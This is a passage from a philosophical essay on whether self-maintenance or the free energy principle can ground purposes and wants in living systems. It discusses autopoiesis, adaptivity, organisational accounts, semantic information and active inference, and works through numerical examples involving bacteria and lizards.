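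The remaining option is to look inside the system. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures whose "brains" are small networks of logic gates. Blocks fall toward each creature one at a time, and the creature has to catch those of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. Each brain began with no connections and could have up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between the sensors and motors. Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and selection favoured creatures that caught and avoided the right blocks.

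Thirteen of the fifty reached a perfect score. Six of those thirteen had evolved brains with feedback connections, so that some elements influenced each other in a loop. In the other seven, signals ran only from sensors to motors. An observer could not tell the two kinds apart by their scores.

Albantakis holds that the difference matters, drawing on integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness. When the hidden elements constrain one another, they form a unit with its own causal border. In a one-way network, elements affect only those further along, so any border around the network is drawn by an observer. On this view, whether a system could have goals of its own depends on its internal causal structure rather than its behaviour.

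The experiment shows that equal success can come from different internal organisation. The further claim that only looped networks could have goals rests on the theory. Albantakis doesn't say that the looped creatures do have goals, since their two hidden elements give them at most three mechanisms to divide any meaning between. Finding information about the blocks inside a creature's brain wouldn't settle whether it has goals, because a researcher may be able to extract information that the brain never uses. "Catch the small blocks" describes what both kinds of creature do perfectly, but the description comes from the selection rule that Albantakis and colleagues wrote.

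## Does keeping itself going give a pattern its own purposes?

Nobody gave *E. coli* a purpose, as engineers did the torpedo. But the cell falls apart if it stops taking in food and repairing itself, and many biologists and philosophers have thought that this gives it purposes of its own, which the torpedo lacks. Sugar seems to be good for the cell and bleach bad for it, whatever any observer wants.

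### A network that makes itself

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that all living things share autopoiesis, or self-production. Their *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components, which in turn regenerate the network through their interactions and mark it off from its surroundings as a distinct thing with a place of its own.

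In a cell, DNA helps specify the proteins. Many proteins are enzymes, which speed up the reactions that make more proteins, DNA, fats and small molecules. The small molecules speed up or slow down other reactions. Fats and proteins form the membrane, which keeps these chemicals close enough together to go on reacting. If this cycle of reactions stops, the cell soon breaks down.

An autopoietic system makes its own parts and keeps its own organisation steady, and it can replace any of its molecules while doing so. A car's parts come from a factory, and the atoms in a crystal hold a fixed arrangement but don't make one another. A thermostat keeps a temperature steady rather than its own organisation. Autopoiesis is a more exact version of Wiener's comparison between a body and a flame. It also helps with the problem of borders that Samengo raised, because a cell builds its own edge, whereas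 an observer has to decide whether a pendulum includes its battery.

Maturana and Varela deny that the cell has a purpose, even that of keeping itself going, in a chapter called "Dispensability of Teleonomy" (teleonomy is the apparent purposefulness of living things, with no life-force behind it). On their view, we explain a machine by showing how its components interact to produce what it does, with each state following from the one before. An observer introduces purposes only by placing the machine in a wider setting, considering an early and a later state together, and using the early one to explain the later in terms of a purpose. This explanation may help a listener picture the machine, but it doesn't identify any process inside it. Maturana and Varela treat functions in the same way, and conclude: "Living systems, as physical autopoietic machines, are purposeless systems."

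Some of Maturana and Varela's own wording seems to conflict with this. They write that autopoietic machines subordinate all changes to the maintenance of their organisation, and García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, notes that theorists now regard such resistance to disturbance as a key feature of teleology. But Maturana and Varela can take "subordinate" to describe which systems still exist, without attributing an aim to them. A cell whose changes didn't preserve its organisation would disintegrate, so the changes in any cell we can find have preserved its organisation so far.

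### Varela's reversal

Varela changed his mind. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002), published after his death, argues that self-production does bring a purpose with it.

The argument starts from Immanuel Kant, who called an organism a "natural purpose" because it is both cause and effect of itself. A tree grows leaves, for example, and the leaves feed the tree. He did not count usefulness to something else, such as a river's usefulness to sailors, as a purpose of nature. He thought people can't help judging organisms in terms of purposes, but he never settled whether the purposes are really there. He also doubted that even a future Newton would explain a blade of grass mechanically.

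Weber and Varela think that autopoiesis explains the circle that Kant could not explain. Varela had earlier taken this as a reason to drop purposes altogether, but he later came to the opposite view through the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas observed that an organism, unlike a stone, lasts only by exchanging its matter. It doesn't depend on any particular atoms, but it always needs new ones. Jonas thought that because an organism has to keep itself in existence and can fail, even the simplest one has a concern with its own continuation.

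On Weber and Varela's account, an organism's basic purpose is to maintain itself, and the things around it acquire value in relation to that purpose. A sucrose molecule becomes food only when a bacterium swims toward it and can use it to keep going. This account improves on inferring goals from behaviour alone, because an organism can pursue something of no value to it. Methylaspartate, for example, attracts *E. coli* without feeding it. If the account is right, we can say that a cell that climbs a methylaspartate gradient is making a mistake, without asking what the experimenters expected.

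The step from "it will fall apart unless it acts" to "its purpose is to avoid falling apart" is less secure. Weber and Varela defend it with Jonas's claim that "life can only be known by life". On this view, people know from their own case what it is to strive to go on existing, and they can recognise the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. That may be how people come to see bacteria as purposeful. But an explanation of human wants can't take human striving for granted. The cyberneticians had also taken it for granted when they traced purpose to voluntary action.

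Cells and people also differ in how they keep themselves going. Weber and Varela say that a many-celled animal is not an autopoietic unit in the way a cell is, because it doesn't construct itself on the same principles. It inherits its autonomy through its nervous system. A theory of people's wants would therefore need to explain what the nervous system keeps going, not just what cells keep going.

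### Adaptivity

Even for cells, self-production alone doesn't distinguish doing well from barely surviving. Suppose one bacterium has enough reserves to last a day and another has enough for a minute. Both are producing themselves, so by the definition of autopoiesis they are doing equally well. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that self-production supplies only an all-or-nothing norm, so it can't explain why one living state would be better for the cell than another. A self-producing system might also be robust enough to survive most shocks without responding to any of them as a threat.

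Di Paolo therefore added a requirement called adaptivity. A system's limit of viability is the edge of the set of states in which it can go on producing itself. An adaptive system can, at least sometimes, tell whether it is drifting toward or away from this limit, and reverse a drift toward the limit before reaching it.

Swimming toward sugar doesn't obviously make *E. coli* adaptive by this standard. The Tar receptor responds to chemicals outside the cell, whether or not the cell is short of energy. But *E. coli* also has a receptor, Aer, that responds to changes in the cell's own energy-producing reactions and steers the cell toward places where those reactions run well. This is much closer to what Di Paolo meant by "adaptive".

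Adaptivity also explains what the thermostat lacks, since a thermostat doesn't fall apart when the house gets cold. Di Paolo requires a system both to produce itself and to regulate itself with respect to the limits of doing so. García-Valdecasas reports that Di Paolo also wanted to derive purposes from a purely descriptive vocabulary instead of assuming them. He may not have managed this, because a biologist can describe Aer, the motors and the cell's energy supply in full, including the fact that the cell tends to avoid states from which it can't recover, and still ask why avoiding them counts as success.

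### Circles and arrows

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, use this question to challenge the enactive approach, the school that grew out of Varela's later work. Enactivists agree with Maturana that an organism's sensing and moving form a closed loop in which neither comes first. For example, what a bacterium senses affects where it swims, which in turn affects what it senses.

A circle, unlike an arrow, has no starting point and doesn't point anywhere. Villalobos and Ward argue that a closed loop likewise has no direction of its own, so it can't be what directs an organism toward its surroundings. In their view, the organism looks directed toward its surroundings because that is where observers happen to be. They compare this to whether a moving object is approaching or receding, which depends on where the observer stands.

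Enactivists also point out that an organism responds to some features of its surroundings and not others, but so does a candle flame. Oxygen and nitrogen dioxide keep it burning, while nitrogen and argon make no difference to it, and nobody infers that the flame values oxygen. Similarly, the water in a mug takes up material from the tea leaves but not from the bag. Villalobos and Ward allow that a closed loop and selective responses might together be enough for purposes, but they think enactivists need to explain what the combination adds, since neither is enough alone.

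The demand is fair, but the picture of the circle leaves out a difference between the loop's parts. The cell's existence depends on the loop and the sugar's doesn't, since the cell starves if the sugar runs out, but the sugar is still there if the cell bursts. This difference doesn't depend on the observer's point of view. Villalobos and Ward direct their argument mainly at loops of sensing and moving, whereas Jonas's case rests on metabolism and the possibility of death.

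Unfortunately for Jonas, the flame has the same asymmetry. If someone blows it out, the air remains.

### A flame, a reaction and a cell

A candle flame helps keep itself going. Its heat melts the wax and turns it to vapour, which burns and produces more heat. The hot gas rises and draws in fresh air from below.

An autocatalytic set does something similar with molecules. A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up in it. If molecule A catalyses the production of B, B catalyses the production of C, and C catalyses the production of A, the set makes more of itself as long as it has raw materials.

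| | Makes its own working parts | Makes its own boundary | Regulates itself near its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Keeps up its heat and air flow, but not its wick or wax | No | No |
| Autocatalytic set | Yes | No, a container holds it | No |
| Cell | Yes | Yes | Yes, in some respects |

Maturana and Varela excluded autocatalysis because the container is independent of the reaction. García-Valdecasas finds this somewhat arbitrary. They had insisted that life depends on organisation and not on particular materials, so it is unclear why the lack of a membrane should be decisive. He thinks the more serious problem is that an autocatalytic reaction does not benefit anything, since the new A molecules are not the same individual molecules as the old ones and the "set" of them is just an abstraction.

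Philosophers of biology including Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio have tried to draw the line differently. On their organisational account, living things differ from flames by having a *closure of constraints*. A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being altered by it while the process runs, as a pipe channels water. Constraints are closed when each depends on others in the system for its upkeep and helps maintain others. For instance, the heart pumps blood to the lungs, and the lungs supply the oxygen that keeps the heart muscle alive. A flame maintains itself as a single pattern, without separate parts that maintain one another.

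This lets us answer "Why is the heart there?" with "Because it pumps blood." Pumping helps maintain the body, and the body maintains the heart, so the heart is still there partly because of what it does. We don't have to look into its evolutionary past, as theorists of selected-effect functions do. The account also allows for failure. As Barandiaran and Rama explain, the way the other organs work depends on the heart pumping at a suitable rate. A heart that pumps too slowly is failing to do what the rest of the body needs it to do.

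Mossio extends this from organs to whole organisms. On this theory, an agent is a system that can interact with its surroundings in ways that its own organisation makes possible and that help maintain that organisation. *E. coli* qualifies when it swims to sugar, and presumably also when it swims to methylaspartate, because the definition requires only a capacity, and this capacity usually gets the cell fed.

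García-Valdecasas has three objections to the organisational account. He doubts that a collection of mutually supporting constraints is enough to make one individual, and thinks a further constraint must hold the collection together. He also argues that something has a purpose only if it is good for someone or something, and that Moreno and Mossio assume such a beneficiary without explaining it. Finally, he warns against confusing a necessary condition with a purpose, since hearts are necessary for heart attacks but causing them is not a heart's purpose.

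Heart attacks are a weak counterexample, because they don't help maintain the body and so aren't functions on the organisational account either. The point about benefit is harder to answer. An autocatalytic set seems to come close to closure, because each catalyst channels a reaction and depends on another catalyst for its existence. Moreno and Mossio must either add a requirement beyond mutual dependence that rules the set out, or accept that having purposes requires less than most people supposed.

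García-Valdecasas prefers a theory by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Deacon noticed that self-organising processes tend to destroy the conditions they depend on. The faster a flame burns, for example, the sooner it uses up its candle. He suggested that in a living thing, such processes limit one another. His model is a hypothetical molecular system called an autogen, in which a set of catalysts that produce one another also produces a molecule that assembles into shells, like the shell of a virus. Shells form fastest where the catalysts are most active, so they tend to enclose the catalysts and stop the reaction before it uses up its materials. If a shell breaks open where there are more materials, the reaction starts again and produces new shells.

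The autogen therefore differs physically from the flame, and chemists could test whether such a system works. García-Valdecasas concludes that the autogen as a whole benefits from what its parts do. But the shell would stop the reaction in the same way whether or not stopping were good for anything. He considers the objection that the theory assumes benefit instead of explaining it, and replies that it is a mistake to demand an explanation of purposes that leaves out benefit. This reply may not satisfy someone who wants to know how physical things could have purposes in the first place.

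### Emergent agency

One response is that purposes appear only when matter is organised in the right way, so it is a mistake to look for them in the parts. Barandiaran (2026), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency back to the protocell, a very simple forerunner of the cell that has to keep interacting with its surroundings to stay alive. He argues that from that point on, scientists need to speak of actions instead of events, norms instead of laws and goals instead of equilibria. He rejects any separate mental substance but also denies that all properties can be derived from lower levels.

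Barandiaran compares amounts of energy to show that agents involve a different kind of causation. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule, yet it can lead millions of people to travel to another country. Physically pushing the same people there would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules.

A large difference in energy shows that the system was carrying or drawing on a supply of its own, but it doesn't show that the system had a goal. Pressing the start button on a washing machine also releases far more energy than the finger supplies. Maturana used washing machines to illustrate how an outside event can trigger a change that the system's own structure determines.

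How much the appeal to emergence achieves depends on the kind of emergence. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad, whom Barandiaran quotes, called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. If purposes were emergent in this sense, physics would not fully explain what an organism does, and the first of the four claims at the start would be false. Biologists have found no such properties in chemotaxis. If emergence means only that organisation makes a difference, physicists can agree, but the account still needs to explain which organisation gives rise to a goal, and why.

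### How much does the cell's information matter?

In *Semantic Information, Autonomous Agency and Non-equilibrium Statistical Physics* (2018), Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert propose a way to measure what matters to a system. A system's state usually carries some information about its surroundings, because the two are correlated, but most of these correlations don't matter to the system. To find the ones that do, Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine scrambling a correlation while leaving everything else unchanged, and ask how much worse the system would then be at staying in existence.

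They measure staying in existence by entropy. The molecules of a living cell have to keep to a comparatively small range of arrangements, while the remains of a dead one can drift into far more. Let $H$ be the entropy of the system's state at some later time. The value of the information is then

$$\Delta V = H_{\text{scrambled}} - H_{\text{actual}} .$$

Take a bacterium with food either ahead of it or behind it, with equal probability. Its receptors favour either running on or tumbling, and 90% of the time they favour the right one. Suppose that a cell that makes the right move lives and a cell that makes the wrong one starves. To keep the numbers small, let a live cell have 16 equally likely states (4 bits of entropy) and a dead one 1,024 (10 bits). If $s$ is the probability of survival, the entropy is

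$$H(s) = h(s) + 4s + 10(1-s), \qquad h(s) = -s\log_2 s-(1-s)\log_2(1-s),$$

where $h(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether the cell is alive. With the receptors working normally, $s=0.9$ and

$$H_{\text{actual}} \approx 0.47 + 3.6 + 1.0 = 5.07 .$$

Now scramble the correlation. Half the cells still run and half still tumble, but at random with respect to where the food is. Survival drops to 0.5, so

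$$H_{\text{scrambled}} = 1 + 2 + 5 = 8, \qquad \Delta V \approx 2.93 \text{ bits}.$$

The cell had only $1-h(0.9)\approx 0.53$ bits of information about the food, but without it the cell loses nearly 3 bits of order. All 0.53 bits count as meaningful, because scrambling any part of the correlation would lower survival. If the cell's state also carried a bit of information about the colour of the dish, that bit would be meaningless to the cell, because scrambling it would not affect survival.

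The value can be negative. Suppose an experimenter usually puts an attractive but useless chemical on the side away from the food, so the receptors favour the correct move only 10% of the time. The entropy is then about 9.87 bits and $\Delta V\approx-1.87$, so the cell would do better if its receptors carried no information about where the food is.

This is probably the self-maintenance tradition's most precise account of significance. It also distinguishes the bacterium from the flame. A flame's tilt carries information about the draught, but if someone could briefly tilt it the wrong way, it would return to the correct tilt and keep burning.

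But low entropy is not the same as being alive. A frozen bacterium may keep its molecules in better order than a swimming one. The result also depends on where the researcher draws the system's boundary and how far ahead they look. A Pacific salmon's sense of its home river has a high value if the researcher counts descendants, but a negative value if they measure how long the fish survives after spawning.

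A deeper limitation is that the measure uses persistence as its standard. It can show how much the cell's information about food helps keep the cell in order, but it can't show that the cell aims to stay in order. It also doesn't identify wants. Knowing where the stairs are can help a thirsty person survive, even though she doesn't want the stairs.

### Habits with norms of their own

People want many things that have little to do with metabolism, so Barandiaran and Rama apply the idea of self-maintenance to behaviour. A habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it, and often the surroundings that support it, which makes the habit more likely to recur. A single habit is more like a parasite than a person. But a person's habits depend on one another, and they think a large enough network of habits forms an identity with its own conditions for survival. An action can then be good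 or bad for this network, as a chemical can be good or bad for a cell.

Within the web, they treat goals as constraints on behaviour. If a goal were simply an attractor, a state that a system tends toward from many starting points, like the marble's place at the bottom of the bowl, an agent could never fail, since wherever it ended up would be its goal. They point out that the primary goal of every living thing would then be to die.

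They suggest picturing a ball on an elastic blanket. The ball follows the blanket's slopes, but its weight also changes them. In this picture, a goal is a temporary shape of the whole blanket, which makes some movements easier than others and changes once the person reaches the goal. The agent is the organisation that shapes the blanket, not the ball.

Goals also serve further goals. In an example from Barandiaran and Rama, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass. There is none in the refrigerator or the pantry, so the guest tries a shop and then a café, which has some. Finding none in the refrigerator was a failure because of what the guest did next. Someone may try again, try something else or give up on the larger goal, and each response relates the failed attempt to the goal it served. Barandiaran and Rama find the same structure in a well-known mistake that infants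 make. After finding a toy several times in one place, an infant may reach there again despite having watched someone hide it in another. They interpret this as a lack of coordination between the infant's goal and its practised movements.

This account explains failure better than one that refers only to survival, and it fits how people go about getting things. But the content of the goal is less clear than it seems in the example. The guest would search in the same way if the goal were ginger ale, comfort or impressing the host. Barandiaran and Rama welcome this, since the drink might serve all of these, but it means that no one can say what this goal is without already knowing the guest's other goals.

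### Wanting what doesn't keep you alive

In 1981 Bobby Sands, an Irish republican prisoner, refused food for 66 days and died. He and other prisoners wanted the British government to treat them as political prisoners. Days after the strike ended that October, the government let prisoners wear their own clothes, which was one of their demands. So part of what Sands wanted came about after his death, when it could not help keep him alive.

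A hunger striker's want differs from a bacterium's pursuit of methylaspartate. The bacterium is responding to the wrong chemical, while the hunger striker knows what food is and what will happen without it, and refuses it for that reason. This is a problem for the view that all purposes derive from keeping the body alive, which would most simply treat both as malfunctions. Wants might still have arisen because they usually help people stay alive, but that would explain why people have wants at all, not what a hunger striker wants.

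The web of habits offers a better answer. A prisoner who has spent years in a political movement has habits of acting, speaking and keeping promises that depend on one another, and giving in might damage them more than hunger does. Barandiaran and Rama mention that people develop partial identities, such as teacher or parent, in social settings. Miriam Kyselo's *The Body Social* (2014) goes further and argues that the human self maintains itself through its relations with other people, and needs both to be distinct from them and to take part in their lives. The hunger strike would then serve a social self while harming the body.

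This explains why someone might choose hunger over disgrace, but it is harder to see how it explains fasting to death. Barandiaran and Rama say that the web of habits depends on a living body, so a fast that kills the body also ends the web. A reputation or a movement may outlast the striker, but a movement's survival counts as the striker's self-maintenance only if the self includes the movement, and then it is unclear who wanted the fast.

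Habits can also have norms that their owner rejects. Smoking keeps itself going effectively, and by the habit's own standard a successful attempt to quit is a failure. The smoker's want to quit can't always be explained by other habits that together outweigh smoking. Some smokers have built most of their day around cigarettes and still want to stop, and that want can be new, weak and supported by hardly any habits.

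The hardest case is someone in severe pain who wants to die and doesn't care about being remembered. Death would satisfy this want by ending the body, the habits and the person's part in any relationship. In Barandiaran and Rama's hierarchy, the highest goal is to maintain the whole organisation of behaviour, and lower goals are means to it, so the hierarchy has no place for a goal of ending that organisation. Barandiaran and Rama could let a goal's content come from the landscape alone, whatever the effect on the web. They already allow that a musician's ambitions may keep guiding years of practice toward a concert hall that no longer exists. But if a landscape can make death someone's goal, self-maintenance may keep the person in existence to have wants without determining what they want.

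## Does the free energy principle turn persistence into preference?

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has proposed a much tighter link between persisting and wanting. According to his free energy principle, anything that persists behaves as if it expected to be in its typical states and acted to fulfil that expectation. If he is right, a system has preferences simply because it persists.

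### From lasting to expecting

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, start from a purely physical description, in which the states of the world change partly by law and partly by random jostling. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A thing that lasts stays within a limited set of states. A lizard's body could in principle be at any temperature, but a living lizard keeps within a fairly narrow range. Someone who recorded the lizard's states for long enough could give each of them a probability.
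2. A boundary separates the thing from its surroundings. Friston calls it a *Markov blanket*, meaning a set of states such that, once we know them, learning about the outside would tell us nothing more about the inside. The outside affects the inside through the blanket's sensory states, and the inside affects the outside through its active states. In a bacillus, according to *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), the cell's surface provides the sensory states and its internal skeleton the active ones.
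3. Because the inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket, particular internal states tend to go with particular external ones. We can therefore read the internal state as a "belief" about the outside, in the statistician's sense of a probability distribution.
4. After a disturbance, the thing tends to return to its more probable states. We can therefore describe it as if it were acting to keep its observations unsurprising.

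The *surprisal* of an observation is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. Suppose a lizard feels warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1. Then

$$-\ln 0.9\approx 0.11 \text{ nats},\qquad -\ln 0.1\approx 2.30 \text{ nats}.$$

When the lizard crawls out of the shade into the sun, its surprisal drops by about 2.2 nats. Most people would say it wanted to get warm, while Friston can say it avoided an observation that was improbable for a lizard. The number 0.9 represents both how often the lizard is warm and how strongly it "prefers" warmth.

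The lizard's average surprisal is about 0.33 nats. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) explains that, over the long run, this average is the entropy of the lizard's states. Keeping surprisal low therefore means staying within a few states.

An animal can't usually calculate surprisal, because it would have to consider every hidden cause of what it senses. Variational free energy is easier to calculate and is never lower than the surprisal. In the form that Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, give, it is

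$$F=-\ln P(o)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s\mid o)\big],$$

where $o$ is the observation, $s$ is its hidden cause and $Q$ is the belief that the internal state encodes. The last term measures how far that belief is from the best one available, given the animal's model of how causes produce observations.

Suppose the lizard feels cold, and under its model the cause is shade with probability 0.9 and a passing cloud with probability 0.1. If its internal state treats the two as equally likely, the last term is 0.51 and $F$ is 2.81. Correcting this belief, which corresponds to perception, lowers $F$ to 2.30. Free energy can't go any lower until the lizard feels something else, so any further reduction has to come from action.

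### Looking before moving

Nothing so far explains why a lizard might climb a stone to look for the sun, since it will be just as cold on top of the stone. In 2015 Friston and several co-authors introduced *expected free energy*, which scores each available policy, or plan of action, by what would probably happen under it:

$$G(\pi)=\text{expected surprisal}-\text{expected information gain},\qquad P(\pi)\propto e^{-G(\pi)}.$$

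Suppose the sun is equally likely to be shining on the left or the right of a wall, and the lizard can find out by climbing. It will feel cold for now whether or not it climbs. Staying put scores 2.30. Climbing scores $2.30-\ln 2\approx 1.61$, because it reveals which side is sunny. If the lizard is otherwise indifferent to what it sees, it climbs with probability $0.2/(0.2+0.1)=2/3$. An agent would just pursue its preferred outcomes if it had nothing left to learn, or just explore if it had no preferences.

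Beni and Friston use this to grade kinds of goal-directedness by "temporal depth", or how far ahead a system's model reaches. They are willing to call a cup of tea cooling toward room temperature goal-directed in a basic sense, but its rate of cooling depends only on the present difference in temperature. They put the weather and natural selection in the same class, and write that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot." A woman who adds cold milk to her tea, by contrast, compares what would happen if she drank it now with what would happen if she added the milk first.

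In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues call systems of the more advanced kind "strange particles", which infer their own actions. *E. coli* apparently isn't one. Krupnik (2025) points out in *Born to act* that signals from its receptors pass straight to its motors, so it can't hold back an action, whereas a honeybee can watch another bee's dance to the end before flying off to forage. He concludes that the bacterium acts without desire.

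This is a sensible boundary that allows for intermediate cases, but it no longer depends on persistence. A stone lasts longer than a bee but models nothing. Yudkowsky's chess program looks many moves ahead, but nothing in its search helps keep the program in existence. If wants require looking ahead, then most things that keep themselves going have no wants, and something like the chess program might have wants without keeping itself going.

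### Stones and pendulums

Consider a tiny pendulum in still air, with molecules knocking it about. In physics, the probability of finding it at a given angle falls off exponentially with its potential energy $V$, so

$$-\ln p=\frac{V}{kT}+\text{constant},$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Because $V$ depends on the bob's height, the pendulum's surprisal is just its height in different units. Whenever it swings back toward the bottom, we can describe it as seeking unsurprising states, and by the lizard's standard it prefers to hang straight down. A stone even has something like a belief, since the temperature of its interior follows the weather by way of its surface.

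Friston's defenders acknowledge that the description requires little of a system. According to *On the map-territory fallacy fallacy* (2022), the claim that a system's dynamics encode an inference follows from treating surprisal as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as a system settles. The marble in the bowl also has a Lyapunov function. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that one could even say a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from silly ones.

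Friston explains what he means by "as if" in *The Physics of 'As If'*, a comment on a 2025 book by the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff. An astronomer can predict the moon's motion exactly by treating it as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, although anyone landing there needs to know about the craters. Friston thinks that, in the same way, a description of large groups of neurons as performing inference can be exact at the right scale. He says that this mathematical equivalence permits several readings of the brain, including a teleological one, which seems to concede that the teleological one is optional. The equation for the pendulum also permits a teleological reading, and physicists do without it. Glick's remark about the principle of least action applies again, because the theorist took the states that the system "aims" at from its behaviour.

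The opposite worry is that the derivation may cover too little. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied some of the simplest systems it should cover, with weak linear connections and random noise. They found that these systems had the required blankets and flows only under severe restrictions, including the absence of any asymmetry between perception and action. A living thing without that asymmetry would be highly unusual. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) replies that blankets may be common after all where parts interact only at short range and the coupling between two parts doesn't depend on any third part. This is a mathematical reason to hope that the derivation applies more widely, but it doesn't show that a lizard meets the conditions.

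These two criticisms apply to different versions of the principle. It covers the stone if it is a style of description, but it might not cover the lizard if it is a theorem with stated conditions. Friston tends to defend the first version by saying that the principle is mathematics, so falsifiability is not a clear goal for it, as *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports. But if the principle is mathematics in this sense, it can't be evidence that lizards want warmth and stones want nothing.

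### A boundary in the world or in the model?

The term "Markov blanket" comes from statistics, where the computer scientist Judea Pearl used it for part of a diagram of variables. In a doctor's diagram where smoking damages the lungs and damaged lungs cause coughing, the blanket around "lung damage" consists of smoking, coughing, and any other cause of coughing, such as a cold. Once the doctor knows these, no other variable in the diagram will help her estimate the damage. The blanket is a set of variables in the diagram, not a physical structure inside the patient.

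Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, call these "Pearl blankets" and distinguish them from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between agents and their surroundings. They argue that Pearl blankets have good empirical support but justify few philosophical conclusions, while Friston blankets could justify more only with strong theoretical assumptions. Friston's third step needs Friston blankets, because if the blanket is only part of a scientist's model, so is the "belief" inside it.

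The distinction may not be so sharp. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that the danger is real but see a continuum between the two. A cell membrane restricts what passes in and out of the cell, and a good statistical model of the cell would reflect that.

Even if Markov blankets were real, there would be too many candidates for the self. Beni and Friston say that blankets need not follow the edges of organisms and can nest inside one another, so a cell, a person and a society may each have one. They also warn against reading features of these models literally. The mathematics allows one blanket around a hunger striker and another around the striker's movement, but it doesn't determine which of the two wants the fast. The theory of autopoiesis did better at identifying a cell's boundary, because the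 cell itself produces that boundary.

### Why not sit in a dark room?

A creature that only wanted to avoid surprise could apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there until it starved, because it would keep predicting darkness correctly.

The standard answer, set out in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), is that surprisal depends on a model of the kind of creature involved. A lizard in a cold cave always senses cold, so its sensations are perfectly predictable in the everyday sense and have zero entropy. But if its model still gives cold a probability of 0.1, its surprisal at every moment there is 2.30 nats, compared with an average of 0.33 outside. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) adds that humans don't expect to spend long in dark rooms, although bats might.

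The lizard leaves only because its model still predicts warmth after months of cold. An animal that learned from experience would come to expect the cave and settle in. To prevent this, theorists give the agent "optimistic" or "stubborn" expectations that resist the evidence, such as expectations of a full stomach and a normal temperature. In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein (2018) considers the dark room a serious problem and argues that the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or require impossible amounts of computation. He thinks the free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false.

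The answer also leaves it unclear whose probabilities these are. If they come from an individual's own history, a patient who has been in pain for 90% of the past ten years would find pain unsurprising and so prefer it. Friston's supporters can appeal instead to what is typical of the species, but most fish die as eggs or larvae, and fish don't prefer to die young. Supporters often count only the states compatible with staying alive, but then survival is the standard because the theorist chose it, as it was when the theories of self-maintenance began. Klein also notes that an animal can exist without being well adapted. A change in the environment can make it sterile without killing it, and the principle explains very little about reproduction.

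### Can a want be an expectation?

If preferences are expectations, psychology might not need wants as a separate kind of state. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry, and so expects itself to press. The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Beyond desire?* (2020) that desires are webs of prior "beliefs".

The obvious difficulty is direction of fit. When an expectation and the world disagree, something has to determine which of them changes. Predictive theories explain this with *precision*, the weight the brain gives a prediction relative to sensory evidence. If the prediction has enough weight, the body moves until the prediction is true.

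Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that precision is zero-sum, so giving a prediction more weight leaves less for the senses. Suppose Nora's hand is by her side, 40 centimetres from a mug, and she reaches for the mug by predicting that her hand is already there. If the prediction gets 90% of the weight and her senses get 10%, then before her hand moves, her brain estimates that it is already 36 centimetres towards the mug. Giving the prediction less weight would make the estimate more accurate, but the prediction would then do less to move her arm. But people can keep track of their hand while reaching, and they correct the movement if something knocks it off course. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) still treats this as a troubling objection.

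Yon and colleagues also mention people with addictions who expect a drug to be unrewarding but feel compelled to take it anyway, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who have strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. In both cases, the person's urge to act doesn't match what they expect the action to achieve.

Klein raised a further problem in 2020. For the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" to cause drinking, it must persist through long periods of thirst without drinking. But it should change as soon as the person learns that the water is contaminated. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but the list of such exceptions would be endless. It is much simpler to say that the person no longer wants the water.

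Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, reply by separating two kinds of model. Models of motor control need no desires, but models of decision-making, which use expected free energy, contain terms for what an agent desires and how strongly, even though these terms aren't labelled as desires. Smith and colleagues simulated an agent that left a dark room for different reasons, and distinguished its drive for information from its drive for reward.

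Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, show that an agent in the standard decision models can believe one thing and want another. These models store what the agent believes about its surroundings in two tables and its preferred outcomes in a third. Suppose an agent prefers seeing red but finds, after a thorough search, that everything around it is blue. Its belief tables change, so it now expects blue, but its preference table still ranks red above blue. The objection from direction of fit therefore doesn't apply to this agent.

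The reply succeeds, then, as a defence of active inference models. It does so by giving up the idea that wants are ordinary expectations. The numbers in the third table are probabilities in form only, since a modeller can turn any utilities $U$ into such numbers by setting

$$P(o)=\frac{e^{U(o)}}{\sum_{o'}e^{U(o')}},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad -\ln P(o)=-U(o)+\text{constant}.$$

Minimising this "surprisal" is the same as maximising utility. If Nora's utilities are 1 for tea, 0.4 for juice and 0 for water, she "expects" tea with probability 0.52, however rarely anyone gives it to her. The formula doesn't require the favoured outcomes to keep her alive, and a modeller could apply it just as easily to a hunger striker.

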